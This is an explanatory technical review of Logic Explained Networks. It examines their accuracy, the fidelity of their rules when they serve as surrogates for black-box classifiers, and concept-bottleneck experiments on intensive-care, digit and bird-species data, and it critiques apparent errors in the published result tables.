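For the entropy-based network, Barbiero and colleagues print a rule for each outcome:

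- recovers ↔ NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT cancer
- does not recover ↔ cancer OR (high age AND NOT normal iv_day_1)

The last feature is apparently the amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. The first rule sensibly associates recovery with the absence of liver impairment. The handbook chapter's version has the same three terms but lacks the first NOT, so it associates recovery with liver impairment, which is probably a misprint rather than something a network learned.

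Although the two outcomes are opposites, a patient can satisfy both rules or neither. A young patient with a stroke and no other illness satisfies neither. An old patient with an abnormal fluid value and none of the three diseases satisfies both. The network always gives an answer because it picks the outcome with the higher score. But each rule comes from its own truth table and selection of concepts, and nothing forces the two rules to be consistent. A doctor who reads only the rule for the predicted outcome would miss such conflicts.

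These rules also have a lower explanation accuracy (66.93%) than the μ network's, though they average only 3.5 terms. Training and extraction took 23 seconds, compared with more than seven minutes for the rule list and a fraction of a second for the decision tree.

### Whether the design costs accuracy

Ciravegna and colleagues expect an end-to-end LEN to lose some accuracy because the network is constrained. Their classification experiment cannot test this because it includes no black box for comparison. The nearest substitute is the ReLU network, which keeps all its connections. The μ network classified about one fewer patient correctly than the ReLU network, and the ψ network about 26 fewer. This suggests that the loss depends on how severely the design prunes connections, and that moderate pruning barely reduces accuracy on these data.

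Barbiero and colleagues made a more direct comparison on MIMIC-II:

| Classifier | Model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 79.05% ± 1.35 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 78.88% ± 2.25 |
| Ordinary neural network | 77.81% ± 2.45 |

There is no sign of a loss here, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule one out. If the results are independent, the difference between the two networks has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of nearly seven.

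The ordinary network was also a weaker baseline than it could have been. Barbiero and colleagues tuned the settings for the entropy-based network and reused them for the ordinary one, changing only the first layer, instead of tuning it separately. It is also unclear whether the ordinary network received the raw measurements or the bands. If it received the bands, the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost through binning.

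The largest loss of accuracy may come from data that the LEN could not use at all. MIMIC-II contains doctors' notes and written reports of X-rays and CT scans. Both teams removed the text, and Barbiero and colleagues also removed measurements taken over time. A note that a patient is no longer responding to treatment could predict survival better than most of the 90 features, and a black box could learn from such notes. A fair test of the end-to-end design would therefore give the black box the full record and the LEN only the concepts. Neither paper describes such a test.

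### Documents and malware

A LEN can process the text that the hospital experiments left out if the words serve as concepts. Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, using the LEN as the classifier, and found that its explanations of individual predictions tended to be noisy and verbose. The extraction procedure explains why. A document contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so an AND that lists every relevant word as present or absent may consist mostly of absent words.

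Their modified method, LENp, perturbs the input words to find better explanations for single documents. Perturbation generally means changing the input and observing whether the prediction changes. If deleting "refund" from a complaint makes no difference, for example, the word doesn't belong in the explanation. LENp's explanations did better than LIME's on faithfulness (whether the words in the explanation drive the prediction) and sensitivity (how much the explanation shifts when the input changes slightly). In a survey, people also found the logic explanations more useful and user-friendly than LIME's scores.

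These results are about the quality of explanations, so they don't show whether a LEN classifies text as well as a black box does. Treating words as concepts loses information, much as binning does. If each concept records only whether a word is present, "not bad, very good" and "not good, very bad" are the same input. The survey measured people's opinions of the explanations, but a person may like a rule without being able to use it to spot the classifier's mistakes.

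Malware detection is a much larger test. Anthony and Giannini (2024) point out that LENs had not yet been tested on a dataset of EMBER's scale. This malware collection has thousands of features and 800,000 samples, about 900 times the apparent number of patients in the MIMIC-II experiment.

The LEN is again the classifier. Giannini (2024), in *Logically explainable malware detection*, reports that LENs were more robust than traditional interpretable methods and performed comparably to black boxes. If this holds up, it is better evidence against a large loss of accuracy than anything from the intensive-care data, because the dataset is large enough that chance has little effect on the measured accuracy. With 80,000 test files and 95% accuracy, for example, the standard error would be less than 0.1 percentage points. But "comparable" performance could still include a small loss, which matters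 in malware detection. A detector that scans a million harmless files a day produces a thousand more false alarms for every 0.1-point increase in its false-alarm rate.

The same work introduces a LEN tailored to malware, whose rules have higher fidelity to the network's predictions. Fidelity matters especially when the network is the only classifier and someone acts on the rule. On MIMIC-II, even the μ network's rules disagreed with its predictions for roughly one patient in nine. At that rate, a security analyst would regularly see a rule that contradicts the alarm it is supposed to explain.

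### What cannot enter

Ciravegna and colleagues regard the need for named inputs and outputs as the main limitation of LENs. A LEN could train on the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, since pixel brightness can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the extraction procedure would return a rule. But the rule would be something like "pixel 401 AND NOT pixel 212 ↔ three", which explains nothing to a reader. It would also fail if the digit were slightly further to the left, because the same stroke would cover different pixels.

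The same goes for sound recordings and for any other data in which a single number has no meaning of its own. Someone has to supply the concepts first, either by labelling each case by hand or by training another model to compute them. Hand labelling is expensive and would have to continue for every new case. A model that computes the concepts avoids this but turns the pipeline into a concept bottleneck.

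## End-to-end: the network beside a black-box classifier

A hospital that already relies on a black-box classifier g may not want to replace it. If g takes named features as input, such as the entries of an intensive-care record, the hospital can train an end-to-end LEN f alongside it. Both receive the same record. The hospital acts on g's prediction, and f learns to imitate g so that a rule extracted from f will also describe g.

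Researchers call a model used this way a surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting decision trees from neural networks, as an early example. The LEN group's handbook chapter, *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, describes this use of a LEN as model-agnostic, meaning it works for any kind of classifier. Training f requires g's outputs but not its weights, so a hospital could explain a vendor's secret model if it can run enough records through the model.

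### The copying loss

The loss is the cross-entropy from the classification task with g's output in place of the label. For one output, summed over the records x, it is

L = −Σ [ g(x) log f(x) + (1 − g(x)) log(1 − f(x)) ]

Suppose g gives a patient a score of 0.7 for death. The patient's contribution to the loss depends on f's score:

| f's score for death | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
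| 0.9 | 0.76 |

The minimum is at 0.7. In general, the derivative −g/f + (1 − g)/(1 − f) is zero exactly when f = g. The loss for this patient cannot fall below 0.61, the entropy of g's score, so a loss well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that f is a bad copy. If the user first rounds g's score up to 1, the minimum moves to f = 1. The LEN then learns g's decisions but not its confidence, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give it the same training target.

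The formula contains no y, so f can be trained without true labels. The hospital can use patients whose outcomes are not yet known. It can also alter existing records and run g on them to generate as many training cases as it wants. Careless alterations can produce impossible patients, for instance with both low and high blood pressure, and f would then learn to copy g on cases that never occur. The hospital still needs true outcomes to check how well g predicts.

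The extraction procedure needs only predictions, and according to the README of the code that Ciravegna and colleagues released, most of the library's logic functions work with any model. A user could therefore build a truth table directly from g's predictions, without f, but with all 90 features the resulting rule would be far too long to read. The LEN f is useful because it selects a few concepts that reproduce most of g's decisions. This selection is also a likely source of error, because g may use all 90 features.

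### Two approximations

The LEN may differ from the black box g, and the rule may differ from the LEN. Suppose a hospital compares all three on 1,000 patients (the numbers are invented). The LEN's prediction differs from g's for 80 patients, and the rule's differs from the LEN's for 60. Both differences occur for 20 patients, and since there are only two outcomes, the rule matches g for those 20. The rule therefore differs from g for (80 − 20) + (60 − 20) = 100 patients, so its fidelity to the black box is 90%.

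For these 100 patients, the doctor sees a prediction of death and a rule that implies recovery, or the reverse. The number would have been 140 if the two kinds of disagreement had not overlapped, and 20 if they had overlapped as much as possible. An evaluation should therefore compare the rule with g directly, because the rule and g can disagree on few or many patients even when the two separate steps have good results.

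The average can also hide where the contradictions fall. Suppose g predicts death for 200 of the patients:

| | Rule implies death | Rule implies recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **g predicts death** | 140 | 60 |
| **g predicts recovery** | 40 | 760 |

The rule contradicts 5% of the predicted recoveries but 30% of the predicted deaths, which are probably the predictions the doctor most wants to understand. A useless rule that never implied death would still have 80% fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two measures that help. The first is fidelity per class, which here is 70% for death and 95% for recovery. The second is the precision of a single rule. Of the 180 patients who satisfy the rule for death, g predicts death for 140, so the precision is 78%.

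The hospital can identify the 100 contradictions because it has both g's prediction and the rule for every patient. It could withhold the rule in those cases, but the doctor would then have no reason for the prediction. It cannot do the same for future patients on whom the rule agrees with g for the wrong reason, because comparing the rule with g's prediction does not reveal those cases.

A LEN that agrees with the black-box classifier on 1,000 patients may still disagree with it on the next one. The survey distinguishes empirical surrogates, which match the original model on a sample, from faithful surrogates, which must match it on every input in a specified domain. A LEN trained with the copying loss is an empirical surrogate.

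### The MIMIC-II experiment

Ciravegna and colleagues tested this arrangement on the same intensive-care data as before. They trained a black box to predict survival and each LEN to copy its predictions. In describing the task, they don't give the black box's type or accuracy. The results below come from the January 2022 revision of the preprint. The last column compares them with results from the classification task, where the same methods were trained on true outcomes.

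| Method | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity | Terms in the rule | Consistency | Same as in the classification task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ network | 79.44% | 71.84% | 88.37% | 15.8 | 71% | All but model accuracy |
| ReLU network | 80.00% | 70.53% | 74.14% | 61.3 | 59% | None |
| ψ network | 76.74% | 51.71% | 55.72% | 24.3 | 26% | None |
| Decision tree | 77.53% | 69.15% | 100% | 66.6 | 40% | All |
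| Bayesian rule list | 77.87% | 71.68% | 100% | 40.5 | 40% | Fidelity only |

By the preprint's definitions, the μ network agrees with g on 79% of patients, while the rules extracted from the network agree with g on 88%. This is possible only if the rules corrected the network's mistakes in copying g more often than they added new ones, with a net gain of about nine patients in every hundred.

More likely, 88.37% is the agreement between the rule and the μ network, as it was in the classification task. If 79.44% is the network's agreement with g, the rule's agreement with g could be between 68% and 91%.

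The decision tree's entries are inconsistent with the table's definitions. A tree and its rule are the same classifier, so they must agree with g equally often, but the table gives 77.53% for the tree and 100% for its rule. The Bayesian rule list has the same problem.

The repeated entries are harder to explain. They match those for the classification task to the last decimal, including the margins of error where the preprint gives them. A tree trained on g's predictions should differ from one trained on true outcomes, unless g's predictions matched the outcomes for the training patients. This can happen, because a flexible black box can memorize its training data. Even then, the two trees' scores on new patients would be identical only if Ciravegna and colleagues measured the first tree against the true outcomes, or if g had also memorized the test patients. Otherwise, someone may have copied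 the figures from one row to the other.

The ReLU network's model accuracy here, 80.00% ± 0.95, also matches the μ network's result in the classification task, including the margin. One such match could be chance, but alongside the others it looks like a mistake in assembling the table.

The published record doesn't resolve these problems. Ciravegna and colleagues repeat in their journal abstract that LENs can help make a black box explainable, but they give no figure there. The code repository includes a notebook for the experiment, and the library contains a random forest and an ordinary neural network as black boxes. The README gives no results for the notebook, though their example for another task suggests how an error could occur. The function that tests a rule compares it with whatever labels the user supplies, and the example supplies the true labels. To measure fidelity to a black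 box g, the user has to supply g's predictions instead.

Running the notebook with both sets of labels would show which comparison the table contains. Until someone does this, the row is evidence only that the method produces rules of a certain length, not that those rules describe the black box.

The preprint also prints one rule for death from each LEN:

- μ network: atrial fibrillation AND stroke AND NOT high first SAPS AND NOT normal first weight
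- ReLU network: stroke AND NOT low first SAPS AND NOT high first SAPS AND NOT low first sodium
- ψ network: stroke AND high age

Stroke is the only concept in all three. Consider an old stroke patient with a medium SAPS score, normal sodium and no atrial fibrillation. The ReLU and ψ networks' rules imply death, and the μ network's rule implies recovery. If all three describe the same black box, at least one of them is wrong about this patient. (They may come from different cross-validation runs, each with its own black box, in which case the conflict matters less.)

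### Same decisions, different reasons

A surrogate can agree with a black box on almost every input and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose g predicts death whenever the record contains a stroke. If nearly all stroke patients, and few others, have an abnormal brain scan, a surrogate that uses only the scan would have very high fidelity. The doctor would conclude that g relies on the scan, although g ignores it.

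LENs are especially prone to this substitution because the parsimony criterion rewards them for using few concepts. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, training tends to drop one of them, and the dropped concept may be the one that g uses.

*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations based on decision trees, gives an example of how easily one can read too much into a surrogate. The black box, an XGB model that combines many decision trees, predicts whether someone's income exceeds 50K. The surrogate, a single tree three levels deep, agrees with the black box on 92.1% of cases and contradicts it on the other 7.9%. The surrogate uses capital gains and education, whereas a separate tree of the same depth, used directly as the classifier, uses capital gains and age.

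*ReasonX* attributes the reliance on education to the XGB model. The surrogate is some evidence for this, but it cannot show that the XGB model does not use age. A three-level tree can test at most three features for any prediction, so it has to leave out most of what a large model uses.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the same inference for language models, where researchers study an open model hoping to learn about a closed one. The paper distinguishes agreement in outputs (prediction fidelity), in internal workings (mechanistic fidelity), and in how much each part of the input matters (attribution fidelity). It finds that neither of the first two implies the third. This undermines the assumption that a surrogate with matching outputs must also have matching reasons. It doesn't show how often a LEN's reasons are wrong, because language models are very different from a classifier with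 90 named features.

The paper recommends validating a surrogate at the level where people intend to use it. This is fairly easy for a LEN beside a black box. If the rule contains "stroke", the hospital can change that entry from 1 to 0 in a set of records, run them through g again and count how many predictions change. It can do the same for concepts that the rule leaves out. None of the measures in the MIMIC-II experiment tests how g's predictions respond to such changes.

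### Rules for a graph network

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) offers better evidence that logic rules can reveal what a black box has learned. The black boxes are graph neural networks (GNNs), which process graphs made of nodes and links. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds.

Graphs do not come with a list of named features, so GLGExplainer has to find its own concepts. It starts from local explanations, each identifying the part of a graph that mattered for one prediction. It groups similar parts into clusters that serve as concepts, then learns a logic formula over them. For molecules, the formula might be "ring AND NOT chain ↔ active" (an invented example).

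The formulas perfectly matched the correct explanation on synthetic data, where the researchers knew it, and matched existing domain knowledge on real data. The second result is weaker evidence because an explainer should reproduce what the black box does, and a formula that matched domain knowledge would be a bad explanation of a GNN that had learned a shortcut.

The paper also reports that the formulas were faithful enough to expose some incorrect rules that the GNNs had learned. Surrogates are meant to reveal such mistakes, which a classifier trained only on the true labels might not reveal because nothing in its training would lead it to repeat them.

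GLGExplainer's formula depends on local explanations, which introduces an approximation. If those explanations highlight the wrong part of a graph, the concepts used in the formula will be wrong. An end-to-end LEN takes the same input features as the black box and doesn't need these explanations.

### Explain the black box or replace it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects using a second model to explain a black box in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. She argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building interpretable models from the start, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

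*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument based on the stakes of a decision. Machine learning developed mainly for tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or one miss could be too many. The paper finds it unclear whether such decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most practitioners for not even trying to build an interpretable model. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

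The objection is particularly awkward for LENs because the copy, f, is itself a working classifier. If f agrees with g on every patient, the hospital can use f and discard g. If they disagree on some patients, some of f's rules explain decisions g did not make. A hospital that keeps g therefore needs a reason to prefer it to f.

The usual reason for explaining a black box instead of replacing it with an interpretable model is accuracy. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* accepts that interpretable models are in principle the best support for decisions, but argues that they are often too simple to generalize well. An approximate explanation of a stronger model may therefore be worth having. Another common reason is that many black boxes are already in use, and people affected by their decisions need some explanation now.

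There is little evidence in this pipeline for the reply that black boxes are more accurate. Neither Barbiero and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-II nor Giannini's work on malware found a clear advantage for them. A black box g might well gain accuracy from doctors' notes or scans, but a LEN that receives only the named features would lack that information and so could not reliably copy g's predictions.

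A black box might also be more accurate because it combines the same features in more complicated ways. In that case, a short rule may miss what makes it better. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this problem in networks that predict numerical values. High-fidelity surrogates often failed to reproduce the networks' advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

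Suppose the black-box classifier g is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and a simple model is right about 800. A surrogate that agrees with g on 940 patients has 94% fidelity, but if g was right in all 60 cases where they differ, the surrogate is right about only 790. Its rules would then be a worse guide to patients than the simple model's. Eshbaugh studied regression networks, not LENs, so how often this happens with logic rules is an open question.

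Using a more accurate black box g with an approximate rule creates a further difficulty when the two conflict. A doctor who follows g keeps its accuracy but has no valid reason for the decision, while one who follows the rule has a reason but gives up g's advantage in that case.

The reply about black boxes already in use is stronger. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) shows that outsiders can build a close numerical copy of a clinical model without seeing inside it. A language model and an analyst each built surrogates for models that predicted either death or "death or dependency". The models tested included clean ones and copies with planted flaws. The language model took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls per run.

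The average distance between the surrogate and the clinical model was 0.126 in log-odds for the language model and 0.186 for the analyst. Log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. If the clinical model predicts a risk of 20%, a difference of 0.126 means the surrogate predicts about 18% or 22%, which is close enough for many purposes.

But an average can hide the kind of flaw an auditor is looking for. Suppose a flaw adds 2 to the log-odds of one patient in fifty, raising a 20% risk to 65%. Missing the flaw completely would add only 0.04 to a surrogate's average distance from the model. An auditor should therefore also examine the cases where the surrogate and the model differ most.

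A rule can be useful for auditing even if it is wrong about some patients, because the auditor can test it on the black box. If a LEN's rule makes atrial fibrillation a condition for predicting death, the auditor can change that entry and see whether g's prediction changes. A wrong rule then wastes some time but doesn't mislead anyone for long. A doctor who is given the same rule at the bedside as the reason for a prediction has no such safeguard, so Rudin's objection seems right for that use unless the black box has been shown to be more accurate.

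A hospital could also let rules make some of the decisions and a black box make the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes such hybrids, including a 2021 method by Wang and Lin that learns the rules together with the set of cases they should handle. Training balances accuracy, the complexity of the rules and "transparency", the share of cases that the interpretable part decides. At a transparency of 0.7, the rules would decide for 700 of 1,000 patients and would be the actual reasons for those decisions. The black box would give the other 300 patients a prediction without a reason.

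## Concept bottleneck: a black box supplies the concepts

For photographs and other data without readable features, the concept-bottleneck pipeline places a black box g in front of the LEN f, so f receives scores for named concepts instead of pixels.

### From pixels to a rule

Ciravegna and colleagues start with images that have q yes-or-no labels each. They treat the first z labels as concepts and the remaining r = q − z as classes:

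- g: X → [0,1]^z turns an image into concept scores
- f: [0,1]^z → [0,1]^r turns concept scores into class scores

For handwritten digits, the ten concepts are "zero" to "nine" and the two classes are "even" and "odd", so q is 12. For birds, the concepts are 108 visible attributes and the classes are 200 species, so q is 308. The user decides which labels are concepts and which are classes. "Albatross" is a class here, but it could be a concept for a network that predicts whether a bird lives at sea.

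The extracted formula φ describes f, and putting g inside it gives a rule about images:

∀x: y(g(x)) ↔ φ(g(x))

In words, an image x belongs to class y exactly when φ is true of the concept scores that g computes for x. One of Barbiero and colleagues' rules for birds is short enough to serve as an example:

white crown AND solid wing pattern AND NOT white under-tail ↔ Laysan albatross

The image appears in the combined rule only as g(x), so "white crown" means that g gave this concept a score of at least 0.5. If g responds to snow behind the bird's head, the rule will still describe f correctly, but the reader will draw the wrong conclusion about the bird. φ does not show how g found the concepts. Checking that requires a separate method, such as covering parts of the photograph and running g again.

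### Three ways to train the two parts

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), which introduced the arrangement, distinguishes three ways to train g and f. The three ways differ in what f receives during training.

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels. It receives g's scores only once both parts are in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns first and then stays fixed. It scores the training images, and f learns from those scores.
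- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimizing one loss, L = L_class + λ·L_concept, where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter.

Independent training does not expose f to g's mistakes. If g confuses grey with brown in poor light, for example, sequential training allows f to learn that "grey" is unreliable, but independent training does not.

Joint training also lets the class labels change g. Suppose a bird has a straight bill and g scores "hooked bill" at 0.1. Raising the score to 0.4 would increase the concept loss from 0.11 to 0.51 but, in this example, reduce the class loss by 0.3. If the concept loss has weight λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.1, so training would favour the original score. With λ = 0.5, the total loss would fall by 0.1, so training would favour the higher score even though it describes the bill less accurately. This is one source of leakage, where a concept's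 score carries information that its name does not describe.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck allows intervention, in which a person corrects a concept and f recomputes the prediction. Suppose g gives a Laysan albatross in shadow these (invented) scores:

| Concept | Score from g | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| White crown | 0.3 | 1 |
| Solid wing pattern | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| White under-tail | 0.1 | 0.1 |

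The rule rejects the bird because its white-crown score is too low. If a birdwatcher sees that the crown is white and changes the score to 1, the rule identifies the species. An ordinary image classifier has no such score for a person to correct.

Whether f also changes its answer depends partly on how it was trained. An independently trained f was trained on exact zeros and ones, so a corrected value matches its training inputs. A sequentially trained f may never have received a score above 0.8 for "white crown", in which case 1 would be outside the range it was trained on. If pruning has removed the concept, as in a μ network, the correction has no effect. The correction also doesn't change g, so g may make the same mistake on the next photograph.

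None of the measures in Ciravegna and colleagues' experiments tests whether corrections improve a LEN's predictions.

### Which scheme the LEN experiments used

Neither LEN paper names its training scheme, but the appendix by Barbiero and colleagues contains good evidence that it was sequential.

The entropy-based network took 172 seconds to train and explain on the bird data, with up to 500 passes through the data on one desktop or laptop graphics card. That is far too little time to also train an image network from scratch, so it must cover only f. This means g was already fixed and the two were not trained jointly.

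The decision trees help distinguish the other two schemes. A tree places each threshold between two values in its training data, so if the concepts had been true labels, every threshold would have been 0.5, as in the tree for the intensive-care data. The digit tree instead contains "one < 0.54" and "five < 0.09", and the bird tree contains "striped back < 0.46". These trees must have learned from g's graded scores, and the LENs presumably received the same input. The two LEN papers report identical accuracies for the trees, so Ciravegna and colleagues' networks probably received graded scores too.

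### Even and odd digits

The MNIST experiment uses images of single handwritten digits. The black box g is a ResNet10, a small image-recognition network, which learns from scratch to identify the ten digits. The LEN then predicts whether the number is even or odd. The table combines results from both papers:

| Classifier | Input | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Concept scores | 99.96% |
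| ReLU network | Concept scores | 99.88% |
| μ network | Concept scores | 99.83% |
| Entropy-based network | Concept scores | 99.81% |
| Bayesian rule list | Concept scores | 99.80% |
| ψ network | Concept scores | 99.80% |
| Decision tree | Concept scores | 99.75% |
| ResNet10 alone | Pixels | 99.72% |

A digit determines its own parity, so f has almost nothing to learn. The accuracy mostly reflects how rarely g confuses an even digit with an odd one. Mistaking a 4 for a 6 doesn't change the parity, so the system can classify parity more accurately than g classifies digits.

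The last row shows a direct black box that predicts "even" or "odd" from the pixels. It made about nine more errors per 10,000 images than the entropy-based network. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. But it doesn't show that the bottleneck itself helps, because the bottleneck's g learned from ten digit labels, which are more detailed than the even/odd labels used to train the direct classifier.

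The μ network produced a pleasingly short rule:

even ↔ NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

This works whenever g recognises exactly one digit. But suppose a messy digit gets 0.45 for "three", 0.40 for "eight", 0.10 for "five" and 0.05 for "nine". No score reaches 0.5, so all five conditions hold and the rule classifies the image as even, although the most likely digit is a 3. The rule would also classify a blank image or a letter as even if no digit scored above 0.5.

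The network can fail in the same way. If pruning left only the five odd digits as inputs, the μ network would receive five scores near zero for an 8. It would receive the same input for a letter that g scores near zero for every digit, so it would have to classify the letter as even too.

Barbiero and colleagues extracted a longer rule with five ANDs, each containing one even digit, such as "two", and NOT for each of the other nine digits. The rule has 50 terms, but it requires an even digit to be present. The scrawl satisfies neither this rule nor the corresponding one for "odd", so the reader can at least tell that something is wrong.

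The usual measures cannot capture this advantage. Every MNIST image contains one digit, so the two rules agree on nearly all of them, and the shorter one scores better on complexity. Selecting by parsimony would therefore pick the rule that fails on unfamiliar images. The five-term rule was unusually short for a μ network, whose rules for this task averaged 80.5 terms.

### Two hundred bird species

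The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) is a harder test. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, such as the shape of the bill and the colour of the wings. The attribute labels are noisy, so Ciravegna and colleagues cleaned them in two steps, the first of which follows Koh, Nguyen and colleagues:

1. If at least half of a species' photographs have an attribute, count it as present for the species, and otherwise as absent.
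2. Keep only the attributes that are present in at least ten species.

This left 108 attributes. A ResNet10 learned to predict them from the photographs, and the classifiers below used its scores to identify the species. The last row again shows a ResNet10 that predicts the species directly.

| Classifier | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Terms in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 92.95% | 95.24% | 3.7 |
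| ReLU network | 92.29% | 87.96% | 60.6 |
| μ network | 92.21% | 93.69% | 14.7 |
| ψ network | 91.92% | 76.10% | 16.0 |
| Random forest | 91.88% | – | – |
| Bayesian rule list | 90.79% | 96.02% | 8.9 |
| Decision tree | 81.62% | 89.36% | 45.9 |
| ResNet10 alone | 93.10% | – | – |

The decision tree's result shows how a chain of yes-or-no tests amplifies g's mistakes. Suppose a path through the tree tests ten concepts and g gets each one wrong in 2% of photographs. If the mistakes are independent, g gets all ten right in only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of photographs. A network can combine many scores, so one wrong score doesn't necessarily change its final prediction.

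The LEN papers do not specify how they computed model accuracy for 200 classes. It is most likely the share of photographs for which the classifier picks the right species. It cannot be the average accuracy of 200 separate yes-or-no answers, because always answering "no" would score 99.5%.

The tree's two accuracies support this reading. The tree predicts by applying its rules, yet its explanation accuracy is 89.36% and its model accuracy is 81.62%. Explanation accuracy averages F1 scores, and a rule for one species separates two classes, "this species" and "any other". The F1 score for "any other" is nearly 100% because almost every photograph belongs there, so an average of 89.36% implies about 79% for the species itself, which is close to the model accuracy. With this averaging, even a rule that never applies would have an explanation accuracy of about 50%.

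If this reading is right, the LEN figures on CUB are surprisingly high. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.31% and 81.00% for two earlier concept bottlenecks and 86.73% for its own. Its image network for birds was a larger ResNet18, pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. A small ResNet10 trained from scratch would normally do worse, yet Barbiero and colleagues report 93.10% for theirs.

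Part of the gap may arise because five-fold cross-validation leaves 80% of the photographs for training, whereas CUB's standard split leaves only about half. A more serious possibility is that g was trained on photographs later used to test f. Its scores for those photographs would then be unrealistically good, and every classifier that used them would benefit. It is unclear from the descriptions of the experiments whether g was retrained for each fold. The LEN figures are therefore best compared with the other rows of the same table, not with results from elsewhere.

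### One set of attributes per species

The vote in the first cleaning step gives every photograph of a species identical concept labels. If at least 30 of 60 photographs show a black belly, all 60 get the label "black belly"; otherwise, none do. A photograph in which a branch hides the bill still has a label for the bill's shape.

The 108 labels thus form a code for the species, and with perfect scores, f could identify any species whose code is unique. Training g on these labels amounts to training it to predict the species in coded form, even though no species name appears among them. This weakens the most encouraging result in the table, the entropy-based network's near tie with the direct black box. The 0.15-point difference is well within the margin of error, but a bottleneck should lose little when its concept labels are derived from the species. The result is poor evidence that attributes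 visible in each photograph would be enough.

Class-level labels also make intervention risky. Barbiero and colleagues extracted this rule:

black belly AND multicoloured wing AND NOT white wing ↔ red-winged blackbird

Male red-winged blackbirds are black, but females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, g learns to score "black belly" highly for females too. If a birdwatcher looks at a female and corrects the score to 0, the rule rejects the right species. To help, the birdwatcher would have to enter the attributes typical of the species, which would require already knowing the species.

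Voting can remove scattered labelling mistakes, but when most annotators make the same mistake, it gives the whole species the wrong label. The μ network's rule for the black-footed albatross includes "medium size", which CUB defines as 9 to 16 inches, although the bird is over two feet long. Either most annotators misjudged its size from the photographs, or g predicted it incorrectly. The same rule requires that the tail *not* have a solid pattern, while the ψ network's rule requires that it does. The species has only one label for this attribute, so one of the two rules must contradict that label.

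The rules are also useful without a bottleneck. Ciravegna and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to predict species and attributes side by side, then used the LENs' rules to reject images whose species and attribute predictions were inconsistent. They tested this on adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. If an alteration changes the predicted species from albatross to hummingbird but the network still predicts a hooked bill, the predictions violate the rule for hummingbirds. The check made the classifier significantly more accurate under attack. But the attacks targeted only the species predictions, and an attacker who knew the rules could try to change the attribute predictions to match.

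### Clustering without class labels

In the remaining concept-bottleneck experiment, the LEN had to sort MNIST images into two groups without any target labels. The black box g supplied twelve concepts: the ten digits, "even" and "odd". Ciravegna and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the groups matched even and odd numbers.

| Network | Match with even and odd | Terms in the rule | Consistency |
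|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 99.90% ± 0.01 | 2.00 | 100% |
| ReLU network | 96.87% ± 3.04 | 2.15 | 45% |
| μ network | 94.91% ± 4.99 | 2.30 | 35% |

The black box had learned "even" and "odd" from labels and supplied both as inputs to the networks, so the networks did not discover the idea of parity. Only f was trained without supervision.

The training criterion is highest when the network confidently assigns images to groups of equal size, with a maximum of 1 bit for two groups. Splitting the images by "even" alone gives almost exactly 1 bit, while splitting them by "three" alone gives only about 0.47, because a tenth of the images go into one group and the rest into the other. A network that has to rely on few inputs will therefore tend to choose "even" or "odd".

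Without those two inputs, the criterion would not favor parity, because all 126 ways to divide ten digits into two groups of five score nearly the same. For example, separating 0–4 from 5–9 would be as good a solution as separating even from odd.

The μ and ReLU networks probably each had one bad run that lowered their average. Nine runs at 99.9% and one at 50% would give exactly the μ network's mean of 94.91% and standard error of 4.99 points. Nine similar runs and one at about 70% would fit the ReLU network's figures. The ψ network's severe pruning is a handicap in the other experiments but helps here because one input is enough.

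### Where the concept labels come from

The main practical drawback of this pipeline is the labelling it requires. CUB has 312 attributes and 11,788 photographs, so labelling every photograph takes about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels. Labelling each species once would take only 62,400, but would bring back the problems of class-level labels. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge the drawback and hope that automatic methods will reduce the work.

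Many recent concept bottlenecks use a vision-language model, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Tapli and colleagues obtain their concepts as follows:

1. A large language model, GPT-3, lists visual concepts for each class name. (For CUB, they also examine the human-made attributes.)
2. The vision-language model compares each image with each concept. The score is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is high when they point in similar directions.
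3. They subtract the mean of the scores and divide by the standard deviation.
4. A small network learns to predict these scores from the features of a separate image model, and a final classifier predicts the class from them.

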